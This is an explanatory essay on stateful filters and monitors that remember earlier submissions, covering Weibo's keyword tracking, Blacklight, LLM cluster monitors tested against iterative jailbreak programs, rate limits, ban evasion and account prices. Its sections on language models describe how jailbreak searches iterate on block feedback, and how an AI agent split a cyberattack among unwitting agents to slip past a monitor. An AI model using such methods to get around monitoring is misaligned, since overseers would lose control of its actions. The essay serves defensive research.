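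*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the difference between stateless and stateful classifiers. A stateless verdict on submission *t* is *C(xₜ)*, which depends on that submission alone. A stateful verdict is *Cₛ(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁)*, where the state *Sₜ₋₁* is whatever the classifier has kept from earlier submissions. The state starts empty, and after each verdict the classifier updates it by a fixed rule *U*, so that *Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)*.

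A filter's record of earlier attempts can be as small as a note that it blocked the same member an hour ago, or as large as a log of everything anyone has submitted this week. The record can help the filter catch a version that would pass if judged alone. It can also keep the submitter from learning whether the last edit helped, because the filter now blocks everything that resembles the original message.

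### Weibo's stricter second check

*Whiskey, Weed, and Wukan on the World Wide Web* (Aase, Crandall and colleagues, 2012) contains an early report of a filter like this, on Weibo. The researchers posted a banned name with extra letters between its characters, and Weibo allowed it. They then posted the name in its ordinary form, which Weibo blocked, and after that Weibo also blocked the version with the extra letters. They concluded that the server apparently kept track of users who had recently triggered a keyword and checked their posts for variations as well.

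Aase and colleagues acknowledge that they ran these experiments informally. Their report is good evidence that Weibo had such a mechanism, but not of how many words it covered or how long the stricter check lasted.

They suggest that Weibo did this to save computing resources. Checking a post for every possible variation of every banned word takes much more computing than checking for the words alone, so it makes sense to do it only for people who have just tried to use a banned word. They similarly suggest that Weibo censored searches more strictly than posts because searches are short and take little computing to check, even if posts matter more to the censor.

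Applying a lower threshold to fewer people also limits the number of mistakes. In the invented figures for the ticket forum, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 for everyone would block 294 more acceptable posts a day. The forum could instead lower it only for members it has just blocked, and only for one day. If the 98 members whose acceptable posts it blocked each wrote one more ordinary post that day, the lower threshold would block about 3 more of those posts than the usual one. It would also block the seller's fourth version, which scored 0.71, but still allow the reworded warning about forged passes, which scored 0.35.

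The forum would block members' honest rewordings that score between 0.6 and 0.8, but allow identical posts from people with no earlier attempts. The stricter check follows the account, so the seller can ask a friend to post the offer instead. Anthropic's filters that become more sensitive for repeat violators follow the same general idea, and they also depend on recognizing the same person across attempts.

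### Catching a search for misleading images

Weibo's filter recorded which users had broken a rule, but apparently did not compare one post with another. Researchers who study image classifiers developed defences that compare submissions, because automated searches for an image that fools a classifier usually submit thousands of almost identical pictures.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first defence to use a history of submissions against such searches. The defence keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network, trained to give similar lists to pictures that look alike, turns each submitted picture into a list of 256 numbers. The software then finds the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold,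 the software reports an attack and the service closes the account.

The researchers set the threshold so that the defence would flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures submitted in random order. They then ran two existing search programs against it, using a standard collection of small photographs. Both programs always found a misleading image, but the first set off an average of 288 detections over about 14,700 submissions, and the second set off 6,377 over about 325,200. The defence therefore caught each program about once every 51 submissions, which is the fastest rate possible because it needs 50 earlier pictures to compare with. Searches designed to get around the defence set off fewer detections, but the most effective of them still averaged 97 for each success.

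An attacker loses an account with each detection, so the strength of this defence depends on how hard it is to open a new one. Chen and colleagues point out that it also does nothing against someone who prepares a misleading picture on another model and submits it only once. Text can be prepared this way too. About half of the rewrites that Jian and colleagues developed against one moderator model also got past another, and a platform using the second model would have no record of the earlier attempts.

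#### One history for all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removed the dependence on accounts by comparing each picture with everyone's recent submissions. It reduces every picture to a small fingerprint to make the comparison fast enough.

Blacklight first rounds the brightness values of the pixels, so that tiny changes disappear. It then lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs for a small colour photograph. It mixes a secret random value, called a salt, into each run and calculates a one-way hash, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. It keeps only the 50 highest codes as the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of these match the fingerprint of any earlier picture, Blacklight rejects the new one.

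A change to one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs (less than 1 percent), so most of the 50 codes will usually stay the same. Attackers can't easily target the runs that matter, because without the salt they can't tell which codes will be among the highest.

Li and colleagues ran five search programs against Blacklight on four image collections, allowing each up to 100,000 submissions. None succeeded. Blacklight usually detected the search within 2 to 7 submissions, though one program averaged 48 before detection. Against the 2019 design, the same programs succeeded in 78 to 100 percent of cases if the attacker switched to a new account after each detection. Because that design clears an account's history after every detection, it flagged fewer than 2 percent of the submissions in each search.

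Blacklight also responds differently, rejecting the suspicious picture but leaving the account open. An honest user whose picture happens to resemble an earlier one loses only one result, while an attacker's search program loses nearly all the feedback it needs. Closing accounts would hurt the honest user far more and the attacker somewhat less, since an attacker may have hundreds of accounts.

### Harmless submissions that look alike

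All of these defences assume that honest people rarely submit near copies. *AdvQDet* describes the usual method, which is to find the earlier submission most similar to the new one and raise an alarm if the similarity exceeds a threshold. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that harmless submissions can also be unexpectedly similar, and it judges the whole sequence of submissions instead of single pairs.

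A security camera, for example, may send a classifier pictures of the same empty car park every few seconds. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed 2,000 camera stills and 5,000 other harmless pictures with submissions from search programs. The table shows average results on the larger of two image collections.

| Defence | Attack submissions detected | Harmless share of flagged submissions |
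|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for these tests | 54% | 0% |
| The method of Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

With its recommended settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged many of the camera stills as attacks. When tuned to avoid this, it missed almost half of the attack submissions.

Lee and colleagues do better by adding a second check. After finding a group of at least 15 similar submissions, they look at how the classifier's scores change from one submission to the next. A search program chooses each picture in response to earlier verdicts, so its scores tend to follow a trend, while the scores of the camera stills go up and down without one. A standard statistical test for correlation over time separates the two.

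This check would be much less useful on the ticket forum. A member who rewords a wrongly blocked warning also responds to each verdict, so the scores would probably fall step by step, like the seller's. A camera, by contrast, doesn't change what it sends in response to a block. The check would also have fewer attempts to compare, because few people would send 15 versions of a forum post.

#### A limit on the trade-off

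Better methods can improve the balance between detections and false positives, but only up to a limit for any given measure of similarity, as Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

Their simplest model describes pictures by numbers and rounds these to the nearest whole number. The defence flags a picture if it rounds to the same result as an earlier one. Suppose each picture is described by just one number. Each ordinary picture should have a whole number to itself, and a false positive occurs when one strays into another's range. Let *f* be the false positive rate. Let *m* be the chance that an attacker's random change moves a picture out of its range when the picture starts exactly in the middle. The chance is higher from any other starting point.

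The attacker escapes detection if the original picture is in its own range, which has probability 1 − *f*, and the change moves it out, which has probability *m* or more. So

detection rate ≤ 1 − *m*(1 − *f*).

Suppose the attacker's changes have a standard deviation of half the width of the range, which makes *m* about 0.32. The defence can then detect at most 71 percent of the altered pictures with a false positive rate of 10 percent, and at most 69 percent with a rate of 1 percent. If the changes are half as large, *m* is about 0.05 and both limits are around 96 percent. In this model, the size of the changes affects the detection limit much more than the false positive rate does.

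The general theorem covers defences that use a similarity threshold. Let *M* be the average distance between two ordinary pictures, and suppose the defence's measure of similarity stretches distances by a factor of at least *K*₁ and at most *K*₂. A false positive rate of *f* then allows a threshold of at most *K*₂*M*/(1 − *f*). The defence misses every change larger than the threshold divided by *K*₁. This gives

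detection rate ≤ the probability that a change is no larger than (*K*₂/*K*₁) × *M*/(1 − *f*).

Lowering *f* makes the right-hand side smaller, so reducing false positives also lowers the limit on detection. The limit hardly matters when changes are tiny compared with the differences between ordinary pictures, because the probability is then close to 1. This was true of most searches for misleading images. Text is less favourable to the defender, because "Two spare seats for Saturday" and "my pair is yours for 180" may be about as far apart as two unrelated posts about the same concert.

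Hooda and colleagues also tested Blacklight and a similar defence on random samples of a million pictures from two collections. Detecting more attack submissions always produced more false positives, and larger changes made the trade-off worse.

### A stateful classifier for language models

People often send AI systems similar requests for good reasons. Thousands of students may ask for help with the same essay question in one evening. A defence for language models therefore can't treat similarity as evidence of an attack. It has to find groups of similar requests and then judge whether each group is harmful.

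Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, published a design for this in May 2026. They built it to catch people who split a harmful task among many accounts, which is a different problem from edited resubmission, but the design suits both. It handles each request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor, which is a language model that judges one conversation at a time, gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
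2. An embedding model turns the request and its conversation into a list of numbers.
3. The software compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores the request with its score and leaves out exact duplicates.
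5. If the request's own score is high, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. It then decides whether to allow the request. In all other cases, the request goes through.

The second model reads the next post that joins a cluster once the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set total and each is above a set minimum. Suppose the ticket forum uses the three highest scores, a total of 2.0 and a minimum of 0.5. Three accounts post offers in the same cluster that score 0.71, 0.68 and 0.66. Each score is below the ordinary threshold of 0.8, so all three posts are allowed. But each is also above 0.5, and together they add up to 2.05, so the second model reads the next post that joins the cluster.

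The software compares each request with cluster centres rather than with every earlier request. If a million requests form 5,000 clusters, it makes 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. The second model is slow but rarely needed, and Brown and colleagues measured almost no extra delay for about 99 percent of requests.

#### More attacks caught at the same cost

The researchers tested the design by hiding attacks among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. In each attack, an AI agent divided a hard cybersecurity exercise among other agents that did not know its purpose. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

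| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1 to 87.2% | 2.35 to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor caught more attacks than the ordinary one with about the same number of false positives. At the larger scale, it could catch 85 percent of attacks with fewer than half as many false positives. But the gain shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large AI service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack of this kind.

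Many honest people would also be affected. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. At a rate of 1.47 percent, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 harmless conversations, which is more than the total number of harmful ones. At 4.30 percent, it would do so in about 1,170. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a newer model might do much better.

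#### Variants from different accounts

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its workings. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The finding most relevant to edited resubmission is that the monitor caught the ordinary jailbreaks among them, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards, more often than the researchers had expected.

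Clustering helped the monitor because people who try to jailbreak a model reuse their prompts. They make small changes and try again, often from another account, and the variants end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off, however long the conversation became. The benefit therefore came from connecting separate attempts, which an ordinary monitor cannot do because it checks one conversation at a time.

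The exercise also showed that ambiguous examples stayed in the clusters too long, causing many false positives, and that some attacks reached the second model late because the software had spread them over neighbouring clusters. The researchers changed the design to address both problems, but they conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### A test against automated searches

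In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of this design against repeated editing. They used two published search programs, PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, whose only feedback was whether the defence had blocked each attempt. For each of 35 prohibited requests, PAIR had 9,600 attempts and Boundary Point Jailbreaking had 250,000. A program succeeded if the defence allowed any version that still contained the full request.

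| | Stateless classifier | Stateful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Success of Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| Success of PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

In this version, the second model checks a cluster as soon as it has five members. If the model classifies the cluster as harmful, the defence blocks every later request that joins it. Both programs send long series of similar requests, so the defence soon blocked their clusters. After that, the programs received only blocks, which gave them no feedback for separating good edits from bad ones. PAIR still succeeded with 3 of the 35 requests.

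The last row of the table shows that, out of a million harmless requests, the stateless classifier would block 3,500 and the stateful one 35,000. The extra 31,500 would be blocked only because they resembled other requests. Blocking whole clusters probably explains part of the increase, because one wrong judgment affects everyone who later writes about the same thing. In the design by Brown and colleagues, the second model judges the current request, so a mistake need not affect later ones.

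The comparison also somewhat overstates the stateful classifier's advantage, because that classifier blocked a larger share of harmless requests. A stateless classifier tuned to block 3.5 percent of them would stop more attacks too, although a program with 250,000 attempts might still get past it. Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches more fairly, at equal false positive rates, and still found an advantage, but a smaller one.

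Other features of the test could make the results look better or worse than they would be on a real service. The runs that measured success contained no harmless requests, so the second model read only clusters of attacks, whereas on a real service it would have to judge mixed ones. The test used general-purpose models with written instructions, and a model trained for the task might make fewer mistakes. The harmless requests used elsewhere in the test came from public collections of chats, which may differ from any one company's traffic.

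Sabolić and colleagues also found that attackers who adapted to the defence could bring their success rate back up to as much as 100 percent. They tested only their own versions of the defence, not any company's, and noted that defences that link requests by something other than embedding similarity may have different weaknesses.

### One member's history or everyone's

A defender has to decide whose earlier submissions to compare a message with. The ticket forum could keep a history for each account and compare the seller's fourth post with the seller's first three, or keep a shared history and compare the post with everything that all members had sent recently.

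A shared history catches a seller who switches accounts, a group of friends who try one version each, and people who copy a wording that worked for someone else. It can also work without account data, as Blacklight and the defence that Sabolić and colleagues tested both do.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) go furthest in this direction in *TwinGate*. They assume that the defender has no reliable information about who sent a request, because attackers can spread their requests over many accounts and connections. TwinGate uses two embedding models. They trained one to place the parts of a harmful task close together, even when the parts concern different subjects. The other is an ordinary model that helps keep the system from flagging people who merely write about the same subject. In tests on tasks that were not in its training data, TwinGate detected more than 76 percent of the harmful tasks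 and flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests.

That false positive rate is far lower than the 3.5 percent in the November test. The two figures can't be compared directly, because they come from different tests and TwinGate's task was to recognise split-up requests, not edited ones. Still, the result suggests that a system trained for the job can use a shared history without blocking one harmless request in thirty.

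The larger a shared history is, the more likely a harmless post is to match something in it by chance. If two unrelated posts have a one-in-a-million chance of looking like versions of each other, and matches are independent, the chance that a harmless post matches at least one earlier post in a history of *n* posts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*.

| History | Posts | Harmless posts with a match |
|---|---|---|
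| One member's earlier posts | 100 | 0.01% |
| Whole forum, one day | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Whole forum, one week | 70,000 | 6.8% |
| Whole forum, 30 days | 300,000 | 26% |

To keep false matches at 0.1 percent when comparing each new post with a week of earlier ones, the forum would need a similarity measure that wrongly matches only one unrelated pair in 70 million. It would probably have to set a stricter threshold, and so miss more of the seller's edits. False matches also come in bursts, because dozens of members write almost the same post within an hour when a band cancels a show.

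The two defences differ in how many similar submissions they wait for and whether these must come from one account. The 2019 design needs 50 earlier pictures from the same account, a number no honest person is likely to reach by rewording one post. Sabolić and colleagues' version needs only five similar requests from anyone, which five strangers can easily send independently. A forum could combine the two by acting on two or three similar posts from one member but waiting for more if they come from different people.

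### What to keep and for how long

A stateful classifier needs a record of what people have submitted, including material that broke no rule. Much of that material is already visible on a public forum, but people who write to an AI system may mention an illness, a dispute at work or a relative's debts, and they have reason to care how long the company keeps their messages. Chen and colleagues warned that storing submissions for longer than strictly necessary creates privacy risks.

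Storage costs give a service little reason to delete its records of earlier submissions. In 2019 the researchers estimated that a user who sent an image service the maximum of 1,800 pictures a minute would generate 10.8 million records in 100 hours, and that storing them in compact form would cost the service 14 cents a month.

Keeping records for longer helps mainly against patient attackers. If the 2019 defence kept each picture for 100 hours, an attacker who avoided all 97 detections by waiting for old records to expire would need 9,700 hours, or more than a year. Blacklight is hard to outwait even if it deletes all its fingerprints every day. Li and colleagues calculated that the fastest of their five search programs would need about three years if it had to wait for the next deletion after every rejection.

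These waits are long only when a search needs hundreds or thousands of attempts, and the seller in the table needed four. If posts were deleted daily, such a seller could send one version each evening and succeed by Thursday, before the concert. Keeping posts for seven days would prevent that. Keeping them much longer would achieve little, because nobody will sell tickets once the concert is over, and Brown and colleagues found that old records cause false positives.

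The contents of the record matter as much as how long it is kept. Blacklight's fingerprints reveal very little, because nobody can feasibly turn them back into pictures, and because the salt changes with each deletion, so fingerprints from different days can't be linked. But this method recognises only copies that share most of their content. If the forum made fingerprints from runs of neighbouring words, those of "Two spare seats" and "Selling two tickets" would have almost nothing in common.

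The defences that work best against rewording need the most revealing records. Recognising a rewording requires an embedding, and someone who has the stored embeddings and the embedding model can embed a particular sentence and look for a match to check whether a member ever wrote it. For the second model to read a cluster, the defender has to keep the text itself.

The forum can store less by keeping only posts that come close to breaking the rule. In the earlier figures, 582 of the 10,000 daily posts score above 0.6. If the forum keeps only those for a week, it holds about 4,000 posts instead of 70,000, and comparing every new post with this smaller history produces fewer false matches. The forum would lose track of a seller whose first attempts all scored below 0.6, but those attempts would have passed anyway.

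### People who reword honestly

An honest member who rewords a wrongly blocked post submits a series of similar posts, just as the ticket seller does. A stateless classifier judges each version separately, but a stateful one may block the second because it resembles the first, so one wrong block can lead to several.

In the invented figures, 240 of the 1,000 blocked members got a later version through. Suppose the forum blocks every post that closely resembles a blocked one. This would stop the 60 members whose posts still contained an offer, but also the 90 whose posts had never broken the rule. The other 90 would still get through because they dropped their offers, so their new posts mean something different.

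The forum does better if a match only sends the post to a more careful check. If a second model detects 80 percent of the disguised offers and wrongly blocks 10 percent of the acceptable posts, the forum stops 48 evasive members and 9 honest ones. But the second model has to check the new post against the rule, or it will repeat the first mistake.

Services that invite people to edit and retry, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, have a particular duty not to make the filter stricter when someone follows that advice. Allowing two or three retries before earlier attempts count against the user would protect most of these people, and would only slightly weaken the defense against programs that make thousands of attempts.

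A shared history can also harm people who have never had a post blocked. The filter may block a member's first warning about fake tickets because it misjudged similar warnings from five strangers. The member can't fix this by following the rule more carefully, and the forum would struggle to explain the block without describing other people's posts.

Corrections therefore have to apply to the history as well as the post. If a moderator reinstates the warning about the man at the gate, the forum should also remove that warning from its record of suspicious posts, along with any judgment on its cluster. Otherwise the filter will keep blocking everyone else who tries to warn people about him.

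## Rate limits, suspensions and the price of new accounts

A record of earlier attempts also lets the ticket forum limit how many more a member can make. The limit doesn't depend on understanding a post, so rewording the post doesn't get around it. But it usually applies to an account, so a member can avoid it by opening another one.

| Measure | Example on the ticket forum | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
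| Limit on all submissions | 20 posts a day | Anyone who posts a lot |
| Limit after a block | Three new versions an hour | Anyone the filter has blocked |
| Escalating delay | A minute's wait after the first block, doubling with each further block | People who keep trying |
| Strikes | One for each blocked post, deleted after 30 days | Nobody, until they add up |
| Suspension | A week without posting after five strikes | Persistent sellers and unlucky members |

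The forum has to set the first limit generously because some honest members write a lot. At 20 posts a day, a seller could make 35 attempts by the second day, enough for an even chance of getting a post past the 98 percent filter. A limit that starts only after a block can be much stricter.

Doubling delays are mild at first but soon become prohibitive. With the delays in the table, *n* attempts take at least 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 minutes, which is 7 minutes for four attempts, eight and a half hours for ten, and 364 days for twenty. The seller who got through with a fourth version at 14:15 had paused for four or five minutes between attempts, long enough to satisfy all three delays.

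### Wikipedia's edit filters

Wikipedia has used most of these measures for years, and much of its system is open to inspection. Volunteers write rules called edit filters, and the software checks every edit against them before saving it. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) describes an invented editor who adds a long string of capital letters to the article on sea otters. The edit triggers filter 50, "Shouting", which applies only to accounts that haven't gained a basic level of trust. The editor sees a warning that the change may be unconstructive, and can then either revise and resubmit it or report a false positive.

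A filter can also just log an edit, tag it for others to check, or disallow it. With the throttle setting, a filter acts only when someone exceeds a set rate, such as a given number of edits to one page within so many seconds. New filters only log edits at first, so the volunteers can see what a filter catches before it affects anyone. The guidelines reserve disallowing mainly for edits that "substantially all good-faith editors would agree are undesirable".

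The same software can block users automatically, but Vaseva and Müller-Birn found that English Wikipedia had never used this feature. Many editors were uncomfortable with letting software block people indefinitely. Instead, when users trigger certain filters, a bot reports them to administrators, who decide what to do.

Other Wikimedia projects chose differently. Polish Wikipedia's volunteers asked for automatic two-hour blocks in *Enable abusefilter blocking ability in plwiki*, a thread on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' public task tracker. They reasoned that two hours would stop a vandal and give a person time to impose a longer block if necessary. Croatian Wikipedia's request, *Enable AbuseFilter "block" action on hrwiki*, also on Phabricator, was for indefinite blocks on accounts but two-day blocks on anonymous editors. The shorter block makes sense for anonymous editors because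 it applies to an internet address, which somebody else may be using next week.

Short blocks also limit the damage when a filter miscounts. In a June 2018 bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, a volunteer described a filter that blocked a user at the first edit, although it should have allowed two actions within a set time before blocking anyone.

### What one success costs

Suppose a submitter needs *N* attempts to get one version through, each attempt costs *q*, a new account costs *c*, and the platform suspends an account after *L* attempts. The attempts cost *Nq* in total. They use up *N*/*L* accounts, which cost *Nc*/*L*. One success therefore costs

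*N*(*q* + *c*/*L*).

A script can write and send a version for almost nothing, so we set *q* to zero. We assume for now that an account costs $0.30 and lasts for five attempts, which makes each attempt cost 6 cents. Getting past a filter that stops 98 percent of independent attempts takes fifty attempts on average, which would use ten accounts and cost $3. The 250,000 attempts that Sabolić and colleagues allowed one of their search programs would use 50,000 accounts and cost $15,000.

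Under the formula, a limit and a classifier reinforce each other. If the forum improves its filter so that each success takes 500 attempts instead of 50, the cost rises from $3 to $30. If it also suspends accounts after two attempts instead of five, the cost rises to $75. But a limit adds little when an attacker can get past the filter in a few attempts. The seller who succeeded on the fourth attempt paid nothing because he or she never reached the five-attempt limit.

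For someone who edits by hand, *q* is the larger cost. If each version takes two minutes and the person values their time at $15 an hour, *q* is 50 cents, so fifty attempts cost $25 in time and $3 in accounts.

A patient submitter can avoid even these costs. If strikes expire after 30 days, one account allows four attempts a month indefinitely without suspension.

### Measured prices

Most large platforms try to limit the number of accounts by sending a code to a phone number, and there is now a market in access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks this market on more than 500 platforms. The table replaces the assumed price with the index's average for each country in the year to July 2025 and keeps the figure of five attempts per account.

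| Price of one verification | 50 attempts | 250,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 (assumed) | $3.00 | $15,000 |
| $0.08 (Russia) | $0.80 | $4,000 |
| $0.10 (United Kingdom) | $1.00 | $5,000 |
| $0.26 (United States) | $2.60 | $13,000 |
| $3.24 (Australia) | $32.40 | $162,000 |
| $4.93 (Japan) | $49.30 | $246,500 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. These prices protect a platform only if it matters where an account comes from. On Facebook, a buyer can use an account registered in another country, and so can choose the cheapest country. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, which reveal the country, and verifications for them cost much more, averaging $1.02 and $0.89 worldwide, compared with $0.10 for X and Instagram.

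A purchased verification may not work. The Cambridge team's attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large supplier and over 90 percent with another. Much of the gap came from the type of number, because many platforms reject virtual numbers, which are easy to buy in bulk. If a buyer paid the average US price of 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first supplier and 29 cents from the second. A platform that recognises virtual numbers can therefore raise the price of an account several times over, until buyers switch to physical SIM cards.

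The figures also leave out everything an account needs besides a phone number. A platform can restrict new accounts until they have been active for a while, as Wikipedia does with filter 50, so a buyer has to wait or pay extra for an older account.

Limits on accounts mainly deter long searches. The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, as calling the costs "absolutely trivial", and for a short search they are. A few dollars will not deter someone with two tickets to sell for 180. Even against the 2019 defence for image classifiers, which closed an account at every detection, the most effective attacker needed only 97 accounts per success, or about $25 at the US price. But a search of 250,000 attempts costs thousands of dollars for one message, even at Russian prices.

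Governments can change these prices too. In April 2025, the United Kingdom outlawed SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards for this trade. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, suppliers had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025. Suppliers operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

### Recognising a returning user

The price of a new account matters less if the platform can tell who opened it. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied this on Wikipedia, where volunteers investigate people suspected of secretly running several accounts. They started with 18,707 groups of accounts, each traced by moderators to one person or organisation. Within each group, they matched a banned account with the next one opened after the ban, keeping only the first such pair. This left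 8,551 pairs.

Half of the successors appeared within about five days of the ban. Successors lasted a median of three and a half days and made a median of 6 edits, compared with 18 days and 15 edits for the original accounts. But 31.8 percent of them outlasted the account they replaced. These successors swore slightly less than before and had usernames less like the old ones, though they were even more likely than other successors to return to the same pages.

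Niverthi and colleagues then trained simple statistical models to recognise evasion from the timing of edits, the pages edited and the language used. They left out usernames, which are easy to change. The table gives the results as AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

| Question | AUC |
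|---|---|
| Will the owner of this banned account come back with another? | 0.78 |
| After three edits, is this new account a successor or an ordinary newcomer? | 0.85 |
| Is this reported account a successor or an unrelated offender? | 0.90 |

For each account already known to be a successor, the model ranked about 50 banned accounts that might have preceded it. The right one was in the top five 99 percent of the time. It usually came first, since the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a first place, ½ for a second and so on, was 0.97.

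That makes the model useful to a moderator who is already investigating someone, but much less useful for screening newcomers. If 20 of every 1,000 new accounts are successors, a model with an AUC of 0.85 might flag two thirds of them and 15 percent of everyone else, which comes to 13 successors and 147 innocent newcomers. Niverthi and colleagues say that moderators shouldn't penalise anyone purely on suspicion, and want such tools to supplement human judgment in egregious cases.

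The study also included only successor accounts that Wikipedia had caught and banned. It therefore leaves out people who changed subject and writing style and were never noticed, as well as people who came back and behaved well. The first omission probably makes evasion look easier to detect than it is. Niverthi and colleagues cite a figure from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10 percent of evaders.

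On the ticket forum, a returning seller may write only one or two posts, which provide little evidence of their writing style. The forum would do better to link attempts across accounts by comparing the offers.

### Strikes earned by mistake

A strike system can punish members for the filter's mistakes. Suppose a member writes five acceptable posts a day, and the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of them. If strikes never expire, the member will collect five after 500 posts on average, or about 100 days. If strikes expire after 30 days, the chance of having five or more at the end of any given month is about 2 percent.

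These figures assume that mistakes affect members at random. In practice, someone who often warns others about fake tickets will collect strikes much faster than someone who writes about guitars. A member who rewords one wrongly blocked warning four times could get all five strikes in ten minutes.

The forum could count all versions of a post as a single strike, but without a separate limit on retries, a seller could then try any number of versions and risk only that one strike. It could instead slow a member down automatically after each block and have a moderator read the blocked posts before suspending anyone. An honest member would then lose some time to the filter's mistakes but keep the account. Reading five posts per suspension is far less work than reading every blocked post.

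EU law contains safeguards of this kind. Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. The law's preamble explains that content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could see this without any real analysis. Platforms must assess each case individually. They have to consider:

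- how many such items the person posted in a given period
- what share these were of everything the person posted
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the person intended, where the platform can tell

The second factor would protect the prolific member in the example, whose five strikes came from 500 posts, more than a seller with five strikes from six posts. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples of what it considers and how it decides the length of a suspension.

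Article 23 wouldn't require the forum to suspend the ticket seller if resale breaks the forum's rule but not the law. The forum could still suspend the seller under its terms, but it would owe the seller a statement of reasons. Small companies are exempt from Article 23.

### Accounts at AI companies

AI companies also suspend people for repeated violations, though they say little about how many it takes. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* says that it warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules and may ban them for repeated violations. For developers who use its models through the API (the programming interface), Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account. OpenAI lists repeated violations despite warnings among its reasons for deactivating accounts. It may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones,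 according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a digest of an OpenAI post. In the cost formula, bans on other accounts count as a loss of accounts the submitter has already paid for.

OpenAI applies stricter rules to its models with the strongest cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a developer can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. The suspension apparently lasts seven days unless support restores access sooner. Many developers run apps with thousands of users behind one account. If a developer labels each user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may sometimes flag legitimate security research.

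According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11 percent of appeals and 0.4 percent of bans. In the second half of 2025, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, a rate of about 3 percent.

The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that more people with good cases appealed, or that its reviewers became more lenient. As with TikTok's reinstated videos, the overturned share is not an error rate, because most banned users never appealed. The total also includes bans for other reasons, such as signing up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

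Mistakes can also affect many people at once. Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's status notices, *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), records that a fault wrongly suspended some users on June 5, 2026. OpenAI resolved the incident in under three hours. A wrongly suspended user whose case looks like an ordinary violation may wait much longer, because no engineer is looking for a fault.

#### Identity checks

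A company can make a new account cost far more than a phone number by asking for identification. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that people may be asked when they use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. They need an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and possibly a live selfie.

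Under OpenAI's *API organization verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation. This rule matters more for repeated attempts, because someone who loses a verified account can't replace it for 26 cents. They would need another person's identity document, and probably that person's face. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key for its programme giving individuals access to more permissive cybersecurity models, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. The key mainly protects against account theft, which matters more as verified accounts become more valuable.

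### Shared connections and anonymous speakers

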